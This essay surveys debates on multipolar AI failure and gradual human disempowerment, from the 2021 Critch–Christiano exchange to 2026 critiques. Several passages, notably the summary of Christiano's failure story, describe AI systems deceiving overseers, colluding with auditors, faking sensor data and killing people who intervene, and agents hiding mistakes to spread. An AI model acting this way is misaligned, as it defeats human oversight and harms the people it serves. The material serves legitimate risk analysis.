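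None of this work follows a real industry over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that researchers need to establish how competition affects safety in each setting. One way to do so would be to study banks after their regulator withdrew a rule requiring people to review automated loan decisions. If banks with different owners and software all dropped the review within a few years, that would be good evidence of a RAAP. If many kept it and stayed in business, competition would not be the control loop that the argument depends on.

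## The 2021 dispute: would well-aligned AI systems prevent it?

Competition could lead to a Production Web only if the AI systems running the companies went along with it. Several commenters on Critch's post asked why a system that served its owners well would do that, since the owners need food and water too. The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano thought the stories described systems that failed their own users. Carl Shulman, who had helped build the 2013 race model, expected governments to step in. Critch maintained that even fairly well-aligned systems could together cause a disaster.

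### Whose goals the companies pursue

Kosoy saw the stories as ordinary alignment failures. The management assistants and DAOs don't do what their owners want, which is the problem single-single alignment research already tries to solve. She agreed that multiple parties could create further problems. Aligned systems with different owners might compete in ways that leave all the owners worse off. An aligned system might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so making it safe must not make it less capable. She suspected that no method could fully achieve this and that aligned systems would need a head start. But she didn't think Critch's stories highlighted either problem.

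Christiano asked why the companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* would aim at "maximizing production" if their AI systems served their shareholders. An aligned company could automate everything, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. It could then give its gains to its shareholders, who could spend them on farmland and clean water. Competition explains why companies produce and save a great deal, but not what happens to the proceeds.

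He asked the same about the ending, where the machines still get their electricity and new factories while people run out of food and oxygen. He would expect aligned systems to put as much effort into securing food as into securing electricity, and he wanted to know exactly how that would fail.

One commenter pointed out that companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. You can own shares in a company that poisons your river, or in two companies, one of which ruins the other. This is a good reason to doubt that today's companies serve their shareholders well, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's objection to the stories, because a system that poisons its owner to raise the price of her shares is not doing what she wants.

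### Boards that stop checking

Critch replied that he had meant the stories to describe a bargaining failure, in which the parties end up with an outcome they all consider worse than an agreement they could have reached. He admitted that he should have made this clearer.

In Critch's explanation, an automated chief executive follows its board's instructions throughout. At first it meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when it misjudges what they want. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board tells it to act without them. It may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because rival boards have done the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody arranges a deal. Critch suggested antitrust law could be one reason.

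Christiano still called this system misaligned, because it keeps the board "locally happy" while drifting away from what the board really wants. He considered this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

Suppose a board tells its automated chief executive to sign contracts without asking, and one contract would drain the groundwater under the directors' own town. The system Critch describes might sign, because the board told it not to lose business. The system Christiano describes would refuse or call the board, because it could predict that the directors would rather lose the contract than their water. If such cases are rare, the calls would barely slow the company down.

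The case is harder if ten thousand contracts each take a little water. No single contract would justify a call to the directors, but an aligned chief executive would add up the water used and report the total. Although the directors would then know about the danger, they could not save the groundwater on their own if rival companies were also draining it. In Critch's story, alignment could therefore inform the directors without solving the bargaining failure between companies.

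Another participant thought the disagreement might depend on how much work it takes to correct the system in these meetings. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned at the start, and boards skip this small amount of work because competitors move even faster. If correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training, the company has bought a system that was never close to doing what the company wanted.

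### A million small errors

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He thought researchers would produce systems that were more or less aligned, and he warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ rather than 1.

The conclusion depends on what the numbers represent. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being one the owner would approve, and errors are independent, the tiny result is the chance that a million decisions include no errors. The expected number of errors is only 100. A company can survive that many errors unless one is fatal or later decisions build on them.

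The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, since companies that use the same AI model may share its mistakes. Errors also matter more if they point the same way. Suppose each decision moves a company 0.0001 units away from what its owners want. A million moves in the same direction add up to 100 units. If the directions are random, most of the moves cancel out, and the company typically ends up about 0.1 units away. Competition gives some reason to expect a common direction, since it rewards errors that save time or money.

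Correction changes the result just as much. If the board returns the company to its course after every thousand decisions, the company never drifts more than 0.1 units, even when every error points the same way. Critch's arithmetic is therefore much more worrying when boards have stopped meeting. He did not rely on systems correcting themselves, because he doubted that a nearly aligned system would tend to become fully aligned.

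Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he thought the systems in the stories were very poorly aligned, because they knew they could do something much better for their owners and didn't care.

### Letting the systems negotiate

Kosoy tried to reconstruct Critch's argument for research on cooperation. The reconstruction assumes that aligning a system always makes it somewhat less capable. Competition then pushes each system to trade alignment for capability, unless the systems can agree to stay aligned. Cooperative systems would gain from such agreements, so companies would have a reason to use these systems once researchers knew how to build them.

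She thought this had merit but saw a weakness. If people had solved single-single alignment, they could ask their obedient systems to design cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw a small chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research, but found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would also solve cooperation. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives wouldn't each warn their boards and then broker a deal.

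The hundred firms that dropped human review would all gain from a deal to restore it, but each would gain more by breaking the deal. They would therefore need a way to check on one another. Their AI systems might help by inspecting each other's records, but this would need permission from the firms' boards and possibly from competition authorities.

Critch did not think a chief executive's alignment with its board would make it good at bargaining with other companies, and Christiano agreed that it wouldn't do so automatically. A commenter gave the example of two systems that each put 90% weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. The numbers below are one way to fill in that example. If one system competes ruthlessly and the other holds back, the first gains 50 units of control and the other loses 50. If both compete, neither gains any. Each system that competes also does 4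 units of damage to human values, which both systems count as a loss. The table shows the payoff to one system.

| | The other holds back | The other competes |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 0 | −8.6 |
| **It competes** | 1.4 | −7.2 |

Each system does better by competing, whatever the other does, so both compete and end up at −7.2 when they could have had 0. Being 90% aligned does not prevent this, because the remaining 10% applies to a much larger payoff.

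The same commenter doubted that aligned systems would behave this way. A system that chooses whatever its owner would approve of on reflection would compete only if the owner approved, and an owner who saw the table would want a deal. Such a system should also get better at bargaining as its general capabilities improve. Two systems too poor at bargaining to avoid ruin would probably also be poor at acquiring resources.

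The remaining worry is that companies might have software that can run a business long before they have software that can negotiate and police a worldwide agreement. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would arise even earlier, among the people developing the technology.

### What it costs to keep spending on people

A company that reinvests everything should gradually outgrow one that spends part of its income on people. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half.

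Even this estimate seems too high. Suppose everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate *s*. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, a person's wealth grows by *G* to the power of *s*/0.99, and their share changes by a factor of

*G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1).

With *s* = 0.95 and *G* = 10,000, this is about 0.69, so the person loses 31% of their share. Losing half would take roughly 28-million-fold growth. The same formula gives the results for other savings rates:

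| Savings rate | Part of original share kept | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | 9,100 times |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

Christiano gave the world's savings rate at the time as 25%. People who kept saving at that rate would lose nearly all their share but still become ten times richer. He thought keeping people safe, at their present quality of life, would take very little of such an economy. Taxes also tend to move money from people who save a lot to people who save less.

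Being ten times richer would help people buy things that factories can make more of. It would help less with land and fresh water, because people would have to outbid owners who had become 10,000 times richer. A small share of total wealth could also mean little political influence. The calculation is less reassuring about the resources that run out in Critch's story than about houses or medicine, and it depends on people's property rights surviving. Christiano considered insecure property rights one of the most obvious ways competition could do harm, along with war between blocs that save at different rates. He wanted more discussion of the treaties that might prevent such wars.

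### The missing advantage

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period, when several powers have transformative AI and organisations that care only about power might quickly outcompete the rest.

In the formula, this claim is about returns. Suppose the person who saves 95% also earns a return one fifth below average because she keeps people in charge of her business. Her share then falls to 12% of what it was, compared with 69% if only her spending holds her back. A return half the average would leave her with less than 1% of her original share. So how far human control slows a business down matters much more than how much the business spends on people.

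Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficient business first develops within A. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. The subculture comes to dominate A, perhaps by building fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. The people in these subcultures have AI that does what they want, but they don't care enough about humanity's survival, and in the end they lose control too.

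Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. If the subculture won because it was willing to use misaligned AI, that would be a failure of single-single alignment. If it won by investing everything, its advantage would be small, because B could quickly improve everyone's life with a small part of its wealth.

He offered Critch one other possibility, Wei Dai's idea that groups with shared values coordinate better than groups without them. Critch thought this was probably the best way to put his own concern. The parts of each culture that maximise production might cooperate so well that they overwhelm the cultures they came from. Organisations in B that wanted influence would often find it easiest to copy those parts or invest in them.

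Christiano was not satisfied and asked for an example of such cooperation and a reason why competition would favour it. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. An American company that freely shares its know-how with Chinese companies loses money, so competition selects against sharing. If it instead sells the know-how at the best price, it is doing what American shareholders want.

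Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. This can happen when a monopoly supplier sells to a monopoly retailer. If both add a large markup, the final price is often so high that they earn less together than they could at a lower price. But their owners share the extra profit, so the example doesn't explain how the owners lose out. The later pricing experiments with language models have the same limitation, since the firms gained and only their customers lost.

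Critch also claimed that competition favours whichever part of a company bargains fastest and has the simplest aims, and that this part gradually takes over the company. Each of its moves would look good for the company, given what other companies were doing. This mechanism is possible, but neither man gave an example of it, and Critch ended this part of the exchange by planning a new post to clear up the confusion.

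### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman agreed with Kosoy and Christiano that good single-single alignment would largely prevent the disasters in the stories, and he added that governments would act. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated in these countries. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

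If single-single alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't lie to it about a coming catastrophe, superintelligent advisers would warn the leaders of every major power that they and everyone else were going to die. The advisers could also help each government stop a domestic company that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, only a handful of powers would need to agree, and they could accept slower growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought this was more like avoiding nuclear war than like climate policy, where costs and benefits are spread across many countries and decades. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

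His argument works best against a danger that is clear, close and fatal. An adviser has less to warn about when the loss of influence is gradual. If an honest adviser told a president that automation carried a 5% risk of lasting harm over forty years but would help win the next election, the president might well take the risk. Governments and companies faced milder versions of this choice in 2025 and 2026.

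Critch asked Shulman how confident he was and gave his own odds. He saw a 10% or greater chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct against its will, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover. Both figures had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments had begun to press for regulation. He did not derive either figure from a model.

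Shulman replied that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He also saw a substantial chance of a rebellion by AI systems from several companies or countries. But he thought competition was dangerous mainly because it would lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom. He therefore thought reasonably good single-single alignment would remove most of the risk.

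On the podcast AXRP (2021) that December, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20% worse in expectation. That figure already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds, since he thought the worst failure would destroy close to 100% of the future's value. His guess measures lost value, whereas Critch's odds measure the chance of extinction by a particular route, and the same disaster could count towards both. Subtracting one number from the other therefore doesn't show how far they disagreed.

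Another commenter tried to describe a war that Shulman's advisers would not prevent. In this scenario, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining with an enemy. The systems recommend threats that would be carried out automatically, and sincerely assure the leaders that these won't lead to catastrophe. Something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

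A participant objected that leaders were unlikely to give incompetent systems so much irreversible control, and that an AI powerful enough to be in charge of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well at many other tasks and assume they would do well at this one, especially under competitive pressure. Armed forces have trusted overconfident bureaucracies before. Leaders might also need the results of cooperation research to test whether a system can handle a conflict, and once a war had started, they might be afraid to take back control. Shulman's argument therefore requires AI advisers that are honest and also know how reliable their advice is.

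### Christiano's own story

Soon after Critch's post, Christiano published "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which he had written some months earlier. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective developers train a system on matches what people want. Christiano said that in the story alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected.

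Machine learning takes over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. People soon can't understand how a factory works or why an investment is good, so they judge the systems by their results. Some early failures frighten them. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game drones let the enemy take a city as long as they keep receiving messages from the city that all is well.

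Each failure is easy to fix. Developers penalise systems for frauds that people discover later, and they add cameras, satellites and auditors, including some who check the other auditors. Countries sign treaties that nobody fully understands but that seem to work, since nobody is dying. Most people are richer and healthier. People could still shut everything down, but no country wants to do so alone because it would lose its military power.

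Eventually the safeguards themselves become too complicated for people to understand. Automated watchdogs can make any situation sound alarming or harmless, so people stop listening to them. Finally, machines take over the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, leaving humans dead or powerless while the records look perfect.

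In Critch's version, boards give up their checks because rivals have done so, whereas in Christiano's, people keep adding checks but these eventually fail. A commenter on Critch's post noted that this counts against relying on good institutions and constant vigilance to control slightly misaligned systems, because Christiano's society tries that and it works only for a while.

Christiano stressed that every machine in his story is misaligned. Each one searches for actions that people will later judge to be good, whether or not they really are. He did not mean the story to be about helpful machines whose interactions went wrong.

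A reader asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that the plan would have to include steps that people could not recognise as bad even when someone pointed out the flaws. He agreed that this made the story more pessimistic than he expected by default. The story also leaves out most of the alignment research that people would be doing at the time with help from powerful AI. Even with that research, he thought there was a reasonable chance that the problem would prove too hard.

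### Which failure to prevent

Rohin Shah, who reviewed both stories for his Alignment Newsletter, found them similar and fairly plausible, though Critch's story emphasised the failure to coordinate and Christiano's emphasised the failure to align AI. Shah thought both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that removing or greatly reducing either failure would make them implausible, and Critch agreed.

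If a catastrophe requires failures of both alignment and coordination, making either failure less likely reduces the risk. For example, if there is a 40% chance that alignment is inadequate, and in that case a 50% chance that coordination fails too, the risk is 20%. Halving either number brings it to 10%. But the two are probably connected, because companies in a race have less time to align their systems. Weaker competition could therefore reduce both numbers. Better alignment could also help with coordination if it gave governments AI advisers they could trust.

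Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but he thought each researcher's own interest in a problem mattered more. Critch wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation because he expected, as he had in ARCHES, that companies would pay for alignment anyway.

Christiano pointed out that companies in the stories are trying and failing to make their systems do what they want. A system that pleases the board and passes every audit could sell well and still be unsafe, so commercial pressure might not produce as much alignment as people need. Few researchers were working on alignment, and it would be hard to expand the field quickly if AI advanced fast. He supported efforts to improve cooperation between people and institutions, but was sceptical of the technical research on interacting AI systems that Critch recommended.

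The two men disagreed less by the end. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his stories and agreed that better alignment on any given date would help. Christiano thought that making AI systems try to do what their users want would be enough to prevent the Production Web, but not enough to prevent every other AI catastrophe.

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how alignment affects when companies deploy their systems. Critch believed that companies deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which may be well before it is reliable enough to keep humanity safe. If so, better alignment could bring deployment forward and leave less time to reach agreements. Christiano thought this conflicted with the stories, in which companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. They left the question unresolved, partly because,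 as Critch noted, non-disclosure agreements covered much of the information about companies' plans.

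## Systemic accounts of losing control, 2023 to 2026

In 2021 Critch and his critics argued mostly about the details of particular stories, such as why an automated company would let its own shareholders run out of water. But even if one story is wrong, people might lose control in some other way. Between 2023 and 2026 several researchers, including Critch, looked for general reasons why people could lose control.

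### Harm without a culprit

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classified the ways AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed the fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to check that they haven't overlooked a way for a system to fail. The branches at each step cover all the remaining cases, so every possible failure falls into a category. Critch and Russell arrived at six types of risk by asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately.

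| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many parties contribute to the harm and none is mainly responsible |
| Bigger than expected | A technology affects far more people than its makers foresaw, as when hate speech generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | The makers want a large effect, but it turns out to be harmful, as when an email assistant learns to make its users distrust one another |
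| Wilful indifference | The makers profit from the technology and don't care about the harm |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals use AI to hurt people, for instance by loading delivery drones with explosives |
| State weaponization | Governments use AI as a weapon |

Critch and Russell classify risks by accountability because it helps people decide where to look for new dangers and what kind of policy might work. They give the example of a complete but useless classification that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. If one company's indifference causes the harm, a law can target that company. Multipolar failure comes under diffusion of responsibility, where no single target exists. Critch and Russell also put the Flash Crash of 2010 in this category.

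One of their stories shows how such harm could build up. Employers start using a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and each arrest makes the next prediction more pessimistic. Courts struggle to ban the algorithm because it uses only information that anyone can find or buy. Nobody planned this, and every employer had an understandable reason to take part. However, the harm in this story is limited to part of society, and the employers and the police could still stop using the algorithm.

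To show how the danger could extend to everyone, Critch and Russell retold the story of the Production Web with some changes. Freight companies join the network, making it more complete. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status instead of simply maximising production. Their software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders. The ending is less certain than in the 2021 version. People might shut the network down and then endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. Otherwise they would go to war with the companies or die out before they could organise a defence.

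Critch and Russell compare a closed loop of industries to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and so must protect the trees. These comparisons make a self-sustaining loop easier to accept, but they don't resolve the earlier doubt about how the loop would obtain every part it needs.

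Critch and Russell's story of a "corrupt mediator" is more modest and in some ways more convincing, and it doesn't require automated factories. Many governments use the same software to negotiate treaties, and the software learns to do whatever keeps officials using it. It settles the small disputes that bother staff, while the agreements become so complicated that governments can't conduct foreign policy without the software. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell classify this as a technology that turned out worse than expected, since one company made the software, but it is also a good example of passive loss of control.

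### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety looked for a general reason in evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection will shape AI systems because they meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for it:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies sell different AI systems, and customers adapt them to different tasks.
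2. Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers build new systems on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data and designs.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks treats demand for a product as a form of fitness, because suppliers keep improving whatever sells well and competitors copy it.

One objection is that customers choose these products, which makes the process more like dog breeding than natural selection in the wild. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers supports this objection. Browsers vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, and selection among them gave people better browsers. People abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as its rival Chrome. If the three conditions hold, some traits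 will spread, but those traits won't necessarily be bad for people.

That depends on who chooses and what they can see. Hendrycks points out that a system can sell well merely by appearing useful. A firm might also prefer an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to one that never breaks the law, since the first has more options. The firm would profit, while the people harmed would have no say in which agent it bought. Eventually AI systems might design their own successors, which would leave people even less influence over the choice.

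Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where *z* is how much of the trait an agent has, *w* is how many successors it leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term measures selection, and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how successors differ from the agents they came from, for instance because developers have removed the trait.

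Suppose half of all AI agents hide their mistakes. Customers think these agents are more reliable, so each leaves an average of 1.2 successors, compared with 1 for an honest agent. If developers can't detect the trait, selection raises the share of agents with it from 50% to 54.5% in one generation, and eventually to nearly 100%. If developers find and correct one in ten of the successors that inherit it, the share instead falls to 49.1% in one generation and eventually settles at 40%. To eliminate the trait, they would have to correct more than one in six.

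Human choice can therefore overcome selection, but only if people can recognise the bad trait often enough. Hendrycks expects generations of AI to become very short, perhaps only minutes. This wouldn't matter in the example if developers could check each generation automatically, but it would matter a great deal if people had to do the checks.

His use of the word "selfish" makes the argument look stronger than it is. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, even without any intention to harm them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word the same way and counts an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is. This definition is broad enough to include a power loom. Competition plausibly favours systems that are selfish in this sense, but it is much harder to establish that it favours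 deception or the pursuit of power. The most relevant example for multipolar failure is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. Each developer gains from using it, and human oversight declines.

### People who would accept being replaced

In 2021, Christiano asked why AI systems that serve their owners would do something fatal to those owners. Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024) gives a new answer, that some owners might not object. He used the word "successionism" for accepting machines as humanity's successors even if people die out within our lifetimes. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thought more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, held this attitude.

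Critch expected a similar share of the general population, 1 to 10%, to tolerate an economy with less and less place for people, and to gain power by doing so. He expected the "machine economy" to flourish while industries that serve people, such as healthcare, agriculture and education, declined, a process he called industrial dehumanization. Technical work on making machines obedient would not prevent it, because they could perfectly obey owners who didn't care whether humanity survived.

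He put the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with human-level general intelligence. Both figures were well above his 2021 estimates. He now expected most of the gradual route to unfold between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. He gave reasons for his pessimism but no calculation, so the figures mainly show how much more worried he had become.

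A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would only need to agree that it was coming and on how to respond, and AI could help them with both. This is a serious difficulty for Critch's account, because a small minority would have to outgrow everyone else. Christiano's calculations from 2021 suggest that the majority would lose little by caring about people. Critch also estimated the minority's size from private conversations, and the people who discuss AI's future with him may not be typical of AI developers. His account is not a pure case of multipolar failure, because some people in it knowingly accept the result.

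### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave a more influential account in *Gradual Disempowerment*, one that does not depend on such people. They began by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it produces what people want, and they admit that the alignment is imperfect.

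People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because institutions can't function without them. A factory owner has to offer wages that people will accept, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is probably more important, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

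If AI does most of the work, this implicit influence disappears. Explicit influence weakens too, since a strike doesn't hurt an employer that no longer needs workers. Institutions then have less reason to provide what people want, even if nobody intends to harm anyone and every AI system follows its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. They might, for example, live comfortably on government payments but have no way to object if those payments stopped. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and other necessities in a world that looks wealthy.

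### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, people matter both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to wages for over a century. You can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of people are paid to grow, ship and serve it, and because you are paid for your work too. If AI did most of this work, the money people now earn from it would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to sell what ordinary people want.

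Besides competition from faster rivals, Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures that push companies to use AI instead of people. Employers must obey safety rules and pay taxes and social security for human workers, but they have few equivalent obligations for AI. And if people expect a profession to disappear, fewer train for it, which makes it harder for employers to hire people even when they want to.

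The early stages might not alarm anyone. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise for some time as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People who judged the change by their pay would be reassured for years. Later, companies might outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing expensive even though most manufactured goods were cheap.

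Culture depends on people because stories, customs and beliefs survive only if people pass them on. Harmful ones can spread, but a custom that ruins a community tends to die out with it. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss, so ideas might one day spread among them without benefiting any human community. These systems could also quickly learn which stories and arguments people can't resist.

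Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave the same way. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's AI to another's without either company intending it. It is weak evidence that culture doesn't need people, because people found Sydney entertaining and spread the posts.

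States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. They contrast such states with rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by oil or other resources. These governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, many more governments might be in that position.

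AI could also replace the people a government needs to carry out its orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay orders they consider wrong, but automated police and officials might do neither. A government might also use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to interpret the law and advise them on changing it, so people would be voting for leaders who had little idea what their governments were doing.

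### How each weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which one institution might correct another, as when a government regulates companies, can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both governments and public opinion. AI companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could similarly pay for campaigns against rules that would slow them down, and then grow richer still.

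Correcting a problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but people now rely on the government for income at a time when it needs them less. If people ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help limit that power, but would also make the government more vulnerable to a culture shaped by AI systems.

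The third problem is that incentives everywhere favor relying on AI. Companies want lower costs, and governments want to keep up with their rivals. Some people with close relationships to AI companions want society to approve of those relationships. An institution under pressure to rely on AI is poorly placed to restrain the others.

### What it does not need

Unlike the Production Web, gradual disempowerment needs neither a sudden discovery nor a self-sufficient network of companies. A human-run factory could stop the Production Web by refusing to sell it an essential part, but the refusal would do little for a truck driver who had lost his job, or for voters whose government no longer needed their taxes.

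This account also suggests why companies that once fed people might stop, which Critch's stories left unexplained. Companies could stop without changing their goals, because people would have less money to spend and governments would have less reason to protect people's property.

However, even a gradual loss of control would require AI to become able to replace people in most of their work. The account also has more trouble explaining why the loss would be permanent. If society still depended on some human workers, they could use that dependence to demand changes. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because they expect people to lose the ability to organise and rebel as well. That is plausible if AI controls the police and army, but it again assumes that the system can work without people, at least in the use of force.

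### Ownership, wages and redistribution

Even if people stop working, they could still own the machines. The economist Tyler Cowen called the gradual disempowerment argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was far from convinced. In a reply quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control and pointed out that people were already copying advanced AI models very cheaply. He expected ownership to be widely spread, with "checks and balances forever". He argued that any single person is already nearly powerless against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against one person, and AI systems in China and America are unlikely to unite either.

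Mowshowitz answered that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to conspire. He argued that it happens because owners who let their systems act alone outcompete owners who insist on making the decisions themselves, until people own systems they don't direct or understand. This answers Cowen's point about conspiracy, though Kulveit and colleagues never assumed conspiracy. It only partly answers his point about ownership, because most shareholders today don't direct their companies either and still receive dividends.

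To keep receiving them, owners would depend on the courts and police that protect property. If those institutions still served people, ownership could provide enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. They did not starve, however, which suggests that relative disempowerment is considerably easier to reach than absolute disempowerment. Many people own almost nothing, so Cowen's answer would help them only if ownership became widespread.

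Another familiar argument from economics is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in the early nineteenth century. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or plan 100 deliveries, while a person can write one report or plan ten deliveries. The AI is better at both, but it could write a whole report in the time it takes to plan a delivery, whereas the person could write only a tenth of one. They can produce more together if the person plans deliveries and the AI writes reports.

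Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people would still have something useful to do as long as AI's time is limited, but it doesn't guarantee them a living. If a company can rent enough computing power to plan ten deliveries for five cents, it won't pay a person more than five cents to plan them. Wages would stay high only if computing power remained expensive because there wasn't enough of it for all the valuable work AI could do. How well comparative advantage protects wages therefore depends on how quickly companies can build more chips and power stations. It also doesn't help people who need land that machines can use more profitably.

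Redistribution could make up for low wages. Kulveit and colleagues object that it leaves people at the mercy of the state, but their argument that governments represent citizens because they need tax revenue isn't decisive. Politicians court pensioners, who mostly don't work or serve in the army, because pensioners vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway was a democracy before the oil and kept taxing its citizens, and pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger people's work. Even Mowshowitz, who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about almost everything else, doesn't consider the link between taxes and representation crucial, and puts more weight on people's ability to refuse work and rebel. No country has tested whether voting rights can survive for long once nobody needs the voters.

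### Would people put up with it?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that accounts like this include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to further losses and almost nothing pushes back. He criticised both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described how manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption could accumulate until society collapsed. He wrote that people appear as onlookers in both accounts, although history suggests that they would organise and fight.

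English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects two political camps to form: people whose livelihoods depend on AI, and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Fear of AI might itself change what happens, much as rumours that a bank is failing can make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which expectations of advanced AI change society so much that they redirect the technology before it arrives.

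He also doubts that the change would happen the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Some countries might limit AI while others adopted it quickly, which makes a worldwide and permanent loss of influence less likely. Kulveit and colleagues see the same differences as a danger, since the countries that gave AI the most freedom might become the most powerful.

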